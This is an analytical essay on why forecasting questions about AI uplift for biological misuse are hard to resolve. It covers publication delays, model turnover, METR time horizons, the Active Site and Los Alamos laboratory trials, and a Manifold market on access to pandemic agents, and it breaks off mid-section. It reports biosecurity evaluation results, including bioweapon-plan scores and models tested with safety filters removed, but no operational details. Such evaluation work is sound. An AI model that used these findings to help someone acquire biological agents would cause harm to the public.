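# Publication delays and model changes as problems for resolving forecasting questions about AI uplift

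## Uplift questions, their dates and the models they name

Uplift is how much more people achieve with AI than similar people achieve without it, usually with only internet access. The term is used mostly in discussions of misuse, such as whether a chatbot would let someone with little training carry out biological work they could not otherwise manage, or help an intruder get into a computer network. Policymakers and AI developers want to know how large the effect is and how soon it will grow. One way to collect opinions on this is to pose a forecasting question, a question about the future with a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. People respond by stating probabilities or placing bets.

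Resolving a question about AI uplift usually requires a study. Researchers spend months running one and often more months publishing it, while developers keep replacing the models being tested. A question can therefore reach its deadline with no result, or with a result about a model that few people still use.

### Uplift studies

An uplift study compares a group given AI with a control group without it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, describes the common arrangement, in which the treatment group may use AI tools and the control group has basic internet access. If 45 of 100 people succeed with AI and 30 of 100 without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Which measure a question uses matters, because a rise from 2% to 4% doubles the success rate but adds only two percentage points.

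Nobody can ethically test a real attack, so researchers pick harmless tasks that resemble parts of one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the meaning of uplift should follow from an explicit risk model, meaning a stated account of how the harm would come about. The paper also warns against testing whether uplift occurred "as a single binary inference", on the grounds that regulators and designers do not currently need a go/no-go verdict and would learn more from seeing how AI changes what people do. But a yes-or-no question on a forecasting platform needs a threshold, and somebody has to judge whether an untidy laboratory result meets it.

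It is hard to keep AI out of the control group. As *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out, search engines now build AI into their results, and participants can open a commercial chatbot at home. Either would shrink the measured gap between the groups. "Internet access alone" is also a different condition in 2026 than it was in 2023, so two studies with the same design but different dates do not measure quite the same quantity. Separately, a small trial can easily miss a real effect, which is why the standard calls for researchers to state what their experiment has the statistical power to show.

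### Who decides, and what the answers mean

Resolving a question means declaring its answer according to written rules, called resolution criteria. Who applies them depends on the platform. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, only administrators may resolve a question, and Metaculus instructs question writers in its guide not to give that authority to anyone else. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, the person who created the market normally decides. Moderators can step in when the outcome is obvious and the creator is inactive or hasn't replied within a day. Polymarket, where people bet real money, writes separate rules for each market. Its *Understanding Resolution Criteria* distinguishes markets that only a named source can settle from those settled by a consensus of credible reporting.

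A question resolves "yes" if its criteria were met by the deadline and "no" otherwise. A "no" may mean that researchers looked for uplift and found none, that nobody looked, or that somebody looked but had not yet published. Anyone who later reads a set of "no" answers as evidence of safety is likely to miss these differences.

Resolving a question N/A cancels it without a yes or no, so forecasts on it are not scored. Metaculus has two labels for this, "Ambiguous" and "Annulled". The Manifold guide *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* treats cancellation as proper when the criteria provided for it in advance. For half-met conditions, it recommends that the creator resolve to a probability, say 75%, and pay out accordingly. That option suits uplift questions rather well, since trials often produce a positive estimate with a wide margin of error, but it leaves a great deal to the creator's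 judgement.

### Five dates

An uplift question involves at least five dates, and a writer who treats them as one will probably get an answer to a different question from the one intended. In a hypothetical example, a company releases Model A, and researchers test it on novices attempting a laboratory task. The novices with AI succeed 45% of the time, and the controls succeed 30% of the time.

| Event | Date in the invented case |
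|---|---|
| Model release | 1 February |
| Test window, in which participants work | 1 April to 31 May |
| Close of forecasting | 30 June |
| Resolution deadline | 30 September |
| Publication of the study | 30 November |

The question can be worded in two ways. The existence question is "By 30 September, will a publicly available AI model raise novices' success on this task by at least ten percentage points?" The publication question is "Will a study published by 30 September find that a publicly available AI model raises novices' success on this task by at least ten percentage points?" If the trial's estimate is right, the answer to the existence question has been yes since the spring. The answer to the publication question is no, because the paper came out two months late.

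The opposite mismatch is also possible. Suppose a small study published in August reports a gain of 20 points, and a much larger study later shows that the gain was due to chance. The publication question resolves yes, though the true answer to the existence question may be no.

Metaculus assumes by default that a question tracks the "true answer" and not the behaviour of a source, unless the question's author stresses otherwise. Its checklist gives an example of each kind. A question about when the World Health Organization will announce the end of the COVID-19 pandemic tracks the announcement, while one about whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record according to NASA tracks the temperature. Under the default, an administrator could wait for the November paper and then resolve the existence question as yes.

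The default does not make the truth easier to find, though. Metaculus also has a policy of rejecting questions that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough to justify the effort. Nobody can measure uplift that quickly, so in practice even a question about whether uplift exists depends on a published study. It is therefore useful to settle the length of the waiting period, which is the time allowed after a question's test deadline for results to be published.

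Requiring a particular source can also cause problems. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but that alone could not resolve the question because the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The essay calls such criteria well specified but misaligned, meaning that they are clear enough to apply but are not about what the forecasters cared about.

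Forecasting closes on the date after which nobody can enter or change a forecast, which may differ from the resolution deadline. In older guidance, Metaculus advised closing most questions shortly before decisive evidence arrives. In the invented case, decisive evidence existed from 31 May, when the last participant finished, but only the research team could see it. Forecasting stayed open for another month, so a team member with an account could have checked the data before forecasting, while outsiders had to guess what it showed.

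The publication lag is the time from the end of the test window to the public release of the result, here six months. Some lag is unavoidable even in tests without human volunteers. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that METR's automated tests of a single model typically take at least one to two weeks, and that there may be a significant gap between starting a measurement and publishing it. Published numbers can also change. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so a question that depended on one of them could have had different answers in February and April.

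Trials with people are far slower. One of the people who ran a laboratory trial with the research group Active Site wrote for METR that four new frontier models (those among the most capable in existence at a given date) launched during the trial. The same person wrote that a rigorous trial can require many weeks, while companies typically leave days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its deployment. If that is right, such a trial will rarely be ready in time to inform the release of the model it tests.

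### What counts as the same model

Model turnover is the replacement of AI models by newer ones, including changes to a model that keeps its name. A product name is a poor identifier because a developer can change the system behind it without announcing a new product. Two people who used a chatbot under the same name in March and in June may have used different systems.

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model, taken during or after training, and it identifies what was tested much more precisely than a model name does. Researchers may receive a different checkpoint from the one the public gets. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its record with the word "early" after the name.

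Two copies of one checkpoint can still behave differently because of their safeguards, meaning the trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account rules that limit harmful use of a model. Researchers may remove some safeguards to test the worst a model could do, but they need them in place to test what a member of the public could get out of it. Both results could correctly be called uplift from the named model, even if they were very different.

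A model's score also depends on the tools and settings used to test it. METR tests each model with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. A weaker scaffold would give the same checkpoint a lower score. Staff use a small set of practice tasks to choose among several scaffolds and make adjustments before running the main test, under limits on time and on how much text the model may process.

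In trials with people, the interface also affects the result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that some of its difficulties grew worse because its system combined video, voice and text through interfaces less refined than those of public products. The note for METR describes a trial's result as the combined effect of a model's maximum capability and people's ability to use it. Outside developers may need months to build good tools around a new model, and a trial run in the model's first weeks will miss whatever those tools add.

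Much of this information, where it exists, is in the system card, the developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards, which usually appears at release. A question writer has to decide how much of it to require. A model-specific question, which depends only on results for named models or versions, is precise but can become irrelevant within a few months. The alternative is a rolling question, which is asked again at set intervals and covers the models current at each round.

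### How far models move during a lag

If some measure of capability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) over a lag of L months. This factor is a rough measure of how stale a result has become.

The best-known candidate for the measure is METR's time horizon, which expresses an AI model's ability as a length of human working time. METR first estimates how long each of its tasks takes a skilled person, mostly by paying professionals to do it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model on every task, usually six times, and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the human time increases. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

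A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which the model usually finishes much faster. The model's chance of success varies among these tasks rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

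In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the frontier advances roughly threefold in the six months between the end of testing and publication (6/3.6 is about 1.7 doublings, and 2 to that power is about 3.2). In the invented case, Model A was already two months old when testing began, and the full ten months from its release to publication give a factor of nearly seven.

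The choice of D makes a large difference. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024.

| Lag | Factor if D is 3.6 months | Factor if D is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 months | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 12 months | 10.1 | 3.3 |

The faster figure fits recent growth better. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which means they doubled about every three and a half months.

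The doubling time is also more robust than the horizons it is calculated from. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the 3.6-month figure would put the six-month factor between 2.9 and 3.6. By contrast, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be off if METR's more skilled professionals took the harder tasks, a possible bias that the check did not test.

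It is less clear how much more capable a model with a threefold longer horizon is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. Outside that range the relation between length and difficulty was close to regular, so the problem is smaller for current models, whose horizons run to many hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for heat. On that view, a model that can handle tasks three times as long is not "three times as capable" in any definite sense.

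The larger difficulty for uplift in biology is that time horizons come mainly from METR's tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where a computer can mark the answers automatically. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, and estimated that one 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Models also lag in judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in the November tests useful. Time horizons do not measure the manual skill a novice needs in a laboratory, or the judgement needed to work out what has gone wrong.

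Even for programmers, a time horizon does not convert directly into uplift. METR notes that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, and that calculating the gain in speed would require records of how long people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. No such conversion exists for biology. The factor of three is therefore best read as a warning that a trial's results may be out of date. If a trial found substantial uplift six months ago, newer models probably provide at least as much, unless developers have tightened the safeguards. But a finding of no uplift is much weaker evidence about the models on sale when the trial is published.

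## Two laboratory trials published months after testing

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the trial organiser writing for METR. That didn't show that a beginner with o3 could do the work by hand. Active Site, a research nonprofit, and a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States each tested this question in a laboratory. By the time each group published its results, the developers had released successors to the models it had tested.

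### How novices did with and without AI

Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates in science or engineering. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked independently in 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The researchers supplied the equipment but very little instruction, so participants had to work out which procedures to follow.

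Participants had five tasks: a warm-up measuring small volumes of liquid, three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus), and a final exercise measuring RNA. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Firewalls blocked the control group's access to AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. In an exit survey, four of the 76 controls admitted using AI at least once during the study and seven gave no answer, so contamination was probably small.

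Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed the core workflow. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four (P = 0.759).

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
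| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main result can resolve some forecasting questions better than others, depending on the measure they use. In percentage points, the difference in completion rates was −1.4, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9, so the trial supports a reasonably firm "no" to a question about a ten-point gain. As a ratio, it was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to about 2.6. AI could therefore have more than doubled the completion rate or cut it by three quarters, so the trial provides almost no information about whether AI doubled novices' success.

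So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The researchers had chosen the sample size expecting, from pilot simulations, that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Outside forecasters also overestimated completion. Their median predictions were 12% without AI and 27% with it, as Parry, Williams and colleagues reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

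More people completed the cell-growing task, so its results are more informative. The AI group was 13.6 points ahead, with a P-value of 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. Among the 128 people who followed the protocol closely, which broadly meant attending at least 35 sessions, the gap was 17 points and the P-value was 0.025. The researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks because they considered each a distinct skill. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about this practice, since a study that checks enough outcomes and subgroups is likely to find at least one "significant" result by chance. A question asking for "a statistically significant gain on at least one task" could therefore resolve either way, depending on which participants the criteria counted.

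After the trial, the researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's public summary gives a slightly different range, 0.69 to 2.4, for "the average novice", so criteria that refer to an interval need to specify the document and the estimate. The AI group also did better on 16 of 17 intermediate steps. I read these results as weak evidence of a modest benefit and fairly strong evidence against a very large one.

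The Los Alamos pilot was much smaller. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to get laboratory bacteria to produce a particular protein. Five used ChatGPT and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Anyone who failed could start again. A final instrument check confirmed that three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the internet-only group had produced the protein.

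That is a gain of 20 percentage points, larger than any in the Active Site trial, but one person's result accounts for all of it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a result at least this favourable to ChatGPT would still happen half the time. A question that required a ten-point gain and set no minimum sample size would nevertheless resolve yes on this result.

The Los Alamos team, which had warned against yes-or-no tests of uplift, also recorded how people used the AI. Volunteers became confused, for example, when ChatGPT invented details about the laboratory's equipment. As a rule of thumb for later studies, the team suggested that the number of people in the AI group should be about 1 divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failed attempt. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, the group would need at least 100 people. Active Site's AI group had 77.

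### Which models the results describe

The Active Site result cannot be attributed to any single model. When the trial began, the AI group could choose among Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, the Gemini 2.5 family from Google, and several OpenAI models, including o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and members of the GPT-4 series. Active Site added GPT-5 on 7 August, in session 28, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in session 35. Participants therefore had GPT-5 for at most 12 of the 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 for at most five.

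The mix of models also differed between tasks. The RNA exercise opened in session 23, so GPT-5 was available for 12 of its 17 sessions. Participants who finished growing cells in July did so without GPT-5.

Participants chose among the models as they liked. The researchers measured use in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes, and reported it by family:

| Model family | Share of tokens |
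|---|---|
| OpenAI models, including GPT-5 from week 5 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 32.6% |
| Claude | 25.7% |

A model that produced a third of the text may have provided much more or much less than a third of the useful advice. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Heavier users were not detectably more successful at growing cells.

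The trial randomly assigned access to a whole collection of models, so it tested the collection as a whole. Comparing people who preferred Gemini with people who preferred Claude would not reveal much about either model's contribution, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. The organiser who wrote for METR notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, and that giving recruited participants another model is straightforward. But measuring one model's contribution would require a separate, randomly chosen group with access to that model alone, and so more participants.

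The models also ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Filters therefore cannot explain the lack of a clear gain, but the result does not describe the products with their filters on. The researchers cautioned against using the result to estimate worst-case risk, because their participants were novices and had no specialised tools built around the models.

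The Los Alamos result is easier to attribute because all the AI came from OpenAI. The company provided o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, and a version of ChatGPT that handled video and voice. But the pilot tested the models together with an interface. Some volunteers found that the AI interrupted them too often, and some had trouble setting up the camera to show their work. Anyone writing a question about "uplift from o1" would have to specify whether a result obtained through that interface counts.

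### What came out before the results did

Active Site's paper appeared on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. All three developers had released new frontier models by then:

- September 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5
- November 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5
- December 2025: GPT-5.2
- February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex

The paper cites the developers' reports on Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, three models that no participant had used. The researchers also pointed to newer AI tools built for biology, and expected novices to get better at using AI as they became more familiar with it. Both changes would make the trial a less reliable guide to 2026.

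The Los Alamos paper came out in December 2025. OpenAI had released o1 as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December. Active Site's participants were already using its successor, o3, in June 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so o1 was well behind the frontier when the pilot's results became public. The model's name and the publication date don't show when the volunteers worked, so they aren't enough to calculate the pilot's exact publication lag or to resolve a question limited to tests carried out in a particular quarter.

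### Where the time went

The organiser who wrote for METR says the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work. Much of that work came before the first session, so it isn't part of the publication lag.

| Stage | What the researchers report | Part of the publication lag? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developing and piloting the laboratory tasks | No |
| Approval | Reviews by an ethics board and a biosafety committee | No |
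| Recruitment | Finding 153 eligible people and training them in safety | No |
| Testing | 39 sessions over eight weeks | No |
| Blinded analysis | Settling the analysis before learning who was in which group | Mostly |
| Review of publication risks | An expert advisory board assessed the risks and authorised publication | Yes |

The analysis was blinded, meaning that the people judging the results did not know which group each participant belonged to. Only two coordinators knew, and they mixed samples from both groups before passing them on for assessment. The statisticians wrote their plan and code before the groups were revealed, and an independent committee of three decided which participants had followed the protocol closely enough to count in the narrower analysis.

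After the last session, the researchers lowered the threshold for success in producing the virus to a fifth of its original value, because they had given participants only small amounts of material. They did this before learning who was in which group, which guards against favouring either group. But a forecasting question that had copied the original threshold would no longer have matched the published outcome.

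The advisory board included specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security. This kind of review adds a delay that most AI studies do not face, since a detailed account of where novices fail could help an attacker. The split of the 180 days between analysis, writing and review is not public. Writing evidently continued until the day of publication, 18 February, because one of the paper's references lists that date as its access date.

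Staffing seems to have been a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, which its organiser, writing for METR, compares with the cost of leading biology benchmarks. The organiser says the main barrier to running more trials is a shortage of skilled people, especially in operations, but expects later trials to go faster now that the team has learned how to run one. Most of the obvious ways to save time, such as reusing the tasks, would shorten the work before testing starts. Researchers could then test newer models, but the results would not necessarily come out sooner after the last session.

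Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe similar difficulties in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. They interviewed 16 people who had worked on uplift studies and found methodological problems throughout the research process. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the Active Site trial, so the two accounts are not fully independent. The paper documents remedies including standard task libraries, which should shorten the design stage, and evaluation systems that track versions, which should make it easier to establish what a study tested.

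The 180 days are a useful guide for setting a forecasting question's waiting period. If a question had required testing to finish by 31 August 2025 and then allowed three months for publication, it would have closed 80 days before the paper appeared. With six months, it would have closed ten days after the paper appeared.

### What a late result is good for

One could object that a trial published this late is no longer of much use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists model changes as a threat to validity, because results from one version may not hold for later versions with different capabilities and behaviour. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which concerns trials of an AI tutor for school science, says that a study can remain valid for the version tested while becoming "progressively less informative about the version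 currently in use". An official deciding in February 2026 whether Claude Opus 4.6 needed stronger safeguards would have learned little from an experiment with Claude Opus 4.

The organiser writing for METR says the trial was still informative because it surprised most of the experts and forecasters consulted, and several lowered their estimates of current risk. It also helped establish how well novices do, which had been a major point of disagreement. The control group's success rate does not depend on which AI model is current, so new models do not make it obsolete. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* makes a similar distinction for schools between models and interfaces, which may change quickly, and functions such as practice and feedback, which stay more stable.

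The value of that baseline is easiest to see in planning a repeat. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where p is the success rate without AI and q the rate with it. The two constants correspond to a one-sided test at the 5% level and a 90% chance of detecting the effect, the standards the Active Site researchers used. Their expected rates of 18.8% and 40.4% give about 72 people per group, close to the 75 they planned for. Starting from the 6.6% they actually observed, detecting a doubling to 13.2% would take roughly 350 people per group. Detecting a gain of 15 percentage points would take about 88. Anyone planning a new trial can now see that one of the same size would do reasonably well at finding a large effect and badly at finding a doubling.

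The baseline is still rough, since five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. A later trial would also need its own control group, because the internet-only condition changes from year to year.

The Los Alamos team is more sceptical, arguing that a single study cannot serve as a baseline for AI systems in general because the systems change so fast and even a new interface could increase or reduce uplift. That is a good reason not to apply the 1.42-fold estimate to newer models, but a much weaker reason not to use the control group's results to judge how hard the tasks are.

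*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still cites the Active Site trial as evidence about laboratory work and specifies that the models dated from mid-2025. It also cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as controls on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. The Active Site baseline therefore does not apply to all biological work, and the two studies could give very different answers to a question about "uplift in biology" that did not specify the kind of task.

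In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported, based on the participants' conversations, that the 2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. If so, the AI group's results became outdated considerably faster than the control group's. The trial is still the right evidence for a question about mid-2025 models, even though it was published in 2026. A question about 2026 models needs a new AI group.

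## A market on access to pandemic agents that closed in June 2025

The laboratory trials came out too late for anyone judging in mid-2025 whether AI was helping would-be attackers. About a dozen people had bet play money on a related Manifold question, *will closed-source LLMs increase access to pandemic agents?*, with a deadline at the end of June 2025. Large language models (LLMs) are the kind of AI behind chatbots, and closed-source ones are available only through their developers.

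The market's creator started from two studies published in early 2024. In these, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, and OpenAI compared people who had an LLM and the internet with people who had the internet alone. Neither found a statistically significant difference in how well people planned a biological attack or answered questions about one. The rules allowed three outcomes:

| Outcome | Condition |
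|---|---|
| Yes | A similar report finds that people with an LLM get "far easier access" to pandemic agents than people without one |
| No | A similar report finds little change from the conclusions of RAND and OpenAI |
| N/A | No similar new report appears |

In this market, "access" means "a theoretical plan deemed workable by biology/virology experts", so nobody has to obtain or make anything. For unclear cases, the creator promised to consult two advisers, Jeff Kaufman and Jasper Götting, and go with the majority view. The creator also disclosed working for SecureBio, which evaluates the biosecurity risks of LLMs, though not on those evaluations.

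The rules don't define "similar" or put a number on "far easier". They also give no start date for new reports, and no way to resolve the market if one similar report supports yes and another supports no.

### The missing outcome

In April 2025 the market stood at 63%, with ten traders. Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets, now lists it as resolved, with 13 traders and a figure of 47%. No surviving public record seems to show whether the market resolved to yes, no or N/A, or why the creator chose that answer. The 47% is probably the last trading price, but Manifold creators can also resolve a market to a probability, so it might be the resolution.

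The written rules don't settle the matter either, because creators sometimes depart from them. In Manifold's *How will the office vacancy rate in NYC change by summer 2025?*, the creator had promised to cancel the market if a named report did not cover the topic. When the report was unavailable, the creator did something other than cancel it. For the pandemic market, we can only work out what the answer should have been.

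### What traders could read by the deadline

One trader argued in the comments that the market could already resolve yes. The trader thought a report only had to show that people with LLMs did significantly better than people with the internet on the same kinds of questions, and that OpenAI's *o1 system card* arguably did so. For that report, 44 biology experts compared several models' answers with answers written by other experts. For accuracy, they preferred the answers from a version of o1-preview without safety training 72% of the time.

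However, the o1-preview answers came from the model alone, and the human answers came from experts using the internet without o1-preview. OpenAI had picked the human answers from the three highest-scoring responses in an earlier test. People may not get the full benefit of a model that outscores them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with LLMs often did worse than the LLMs alone. On a molecular biology test, the assisted novices scored 25% and the best model scored 49%.

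OpenAI also gave six experts o1-preview for a week, and all six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. The system card's overview describes this as a comparison of experts with and without the model, but its account of the test mentions no control group. OpenAI concluded that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not enable non-experts to create one. The essay *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* also treats the results as evidence about trained experts that doesn't settle the question about novices. The trader was right that help for experts might be enough, since half the participants in OpenAI's 2024 study had biology PhDs, but the lack of a proper comparison is a bigger problem.

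OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test much more like the earlier studies. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about biological threats with help from the internet, GPT-4o or a research version that would not refuse. It rated the biological risk as low, which favours a "no" if the report was recent enough to count as new. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from December 2024, also found no significant increase in risk in any study that had compared LLMs to internet access.

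The best candidate for resolving the market "yes" was a trial reported on 22 May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
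| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

This trial compared people with and without AI and, like RAND's, had them write plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) described a 2023 experiment, apparently RAND's, as having "a similar research design". That supports counting the trial as similar, though traders could not have read this description before the deadline.

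It is harder to say whether the result was large enough, partly because the system card does not explain the ± figures. If they are standard errors, the 38-point gap between the Opus 4 group and the controls is about two standard errors, close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance. If they are standard deviations among participants, the gap is about six standard errors. Anthropic's own thresholds don't settle the question either. The company had estimated that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below both, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

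The resolution also depends on how the market defines access. All the participants, including those with Opus 4, made critical failures, so experts probably would not have called any of the plans workable. If access requires a workable plan, the trial did not find "far easier access". But a ratio of 2.53 is hard to call "little change" from studies that found no significant difference, so the result does not cleanly satisfy either the "yes" or the "no" condition.

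| Report | Similar to the 2024 studies? | People with and without AI? | Large enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 system card | Similar questions, different design | No | Unknown for people using the model |
| GPT-4o system card | Very close to OpenAI's study | Yes | No, judging by the low risk rating |
| Claude Opus 4 trial | Close to RAND's study | Yes | Arguable: much better plans, all with critical failures |

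"Yes" seems slightly the better answer. The creator asked whether access would become easier, which suggests a matter of degree, and had treated RAND's scores for how viable plans were as a measure of ease of access. A reader who put more weight on the word "workable" could reasonably disagree, and the advisers were there to settle such disputes. N/A would be right only if the creator excluded all developers' system cards from "similar" reports, which would be odd because OpenAI had run one of the two original studies.

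Another market was much easier to resolve from the same system card. Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* concerned a risk level defined by Anthropic, and its creator could rely on a public announcement. It resolved yes on 23 May, the day after Opus 4's release. However, Anthropic had not found that the model was dangerous at that level. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the company calling its stronger safeguards "precautionary and provisional".

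### Evidence that was still on its way

Zhang and colleagues were already collecting data when Opus 4 came out, and they added it to the models their participants could use. Their paper appeared in February 2026 and is the source of the 4.16-fold gain mentioned earlier, which is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. Either figure would probably qualify as "far easier" if answering questions counted as access.

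The task in that study most like drawing up a plan was a long virology design problem. People with LLMs did no better on it than controls, scoring 53% compared with 58%. The researchers suspect that giving every participant the key scientific paper reduced the potential benefit of LLMs. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

Götting, one of the market's two advisers, is a co-author of this paper. An adviser who knows the field well enough to judge a report is quite likely to be working on the next one, and may have to decide whether a published study is enough while their own is still in progress. Here, the authors who collected the data did not receive results until collection had ended. Question writers could ask advisers to disclose such work, just as this market's creator disclosed their own job.

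*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial, which began only four days before the deadline. The trial tested laboratory work, so it would not have counted under the market's definition of access even if it had finished on time. The same is true of the Los Alamos pilot.

The finding closest to the market's wording came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in a report published on 18 December 2025.

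According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for a virology task as those using only the internet. A feasible protocol is close to "a theoretical plan deemed workable", but the report appeared almost six months after the deadline.

### How the answer depends on the date that counts

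The market's title asks about the state of the world by the end of June, while its rules ask what reports find. A stricter writer would have had to choose one of these dates:

| What must happen by 30 June | Evidence that counts | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The Opus 4 trial and the earlier system cards | Disputed, leaning yes |
| End of testing, with publication allowed later | The same, plus Zhang and colleagues and AISI if they had finished testing | Yes, if either counts |
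| Start of testing, with publication allowed later | The same, plus Active Site if laboratory work counts | Yes for planning, no clear gain in the laboratory |
| Existence of the uplift itself | Anything published later about models available in June | Probably yes for planning |

Readings that go by the test date depend on details that published reports often leave out. Zhang and colleagues were halfway through data collection around 22 May, so they may or may not have finished by 30 June. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, so the tests behind the fivefold figure could have been run before or after the deadline.

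Under the existence reading, the model's release date matters more than the test date. A study from the autumn of 2025 could still show what people were able to do with a model on sale in June. The Active Site result fits this reading poorly because participants gained access to newer models in August. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This is consistent with a "yes" on plans and a "no" on laboratory skills.

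### Cancelling the market or defaulting to "no"

Many forecasting questions have no N/A rule for missing evidence and resolve "no" if nothing turns up, which changes how to interpret their prices. Let *a* be the probability that a similar report appears and finds far easier access, *b* the probability that one appears and finds little change, and *c* the probability that none appears. A trader pays *q* for a "yes" share, which pays 1 if the market resolves yes.

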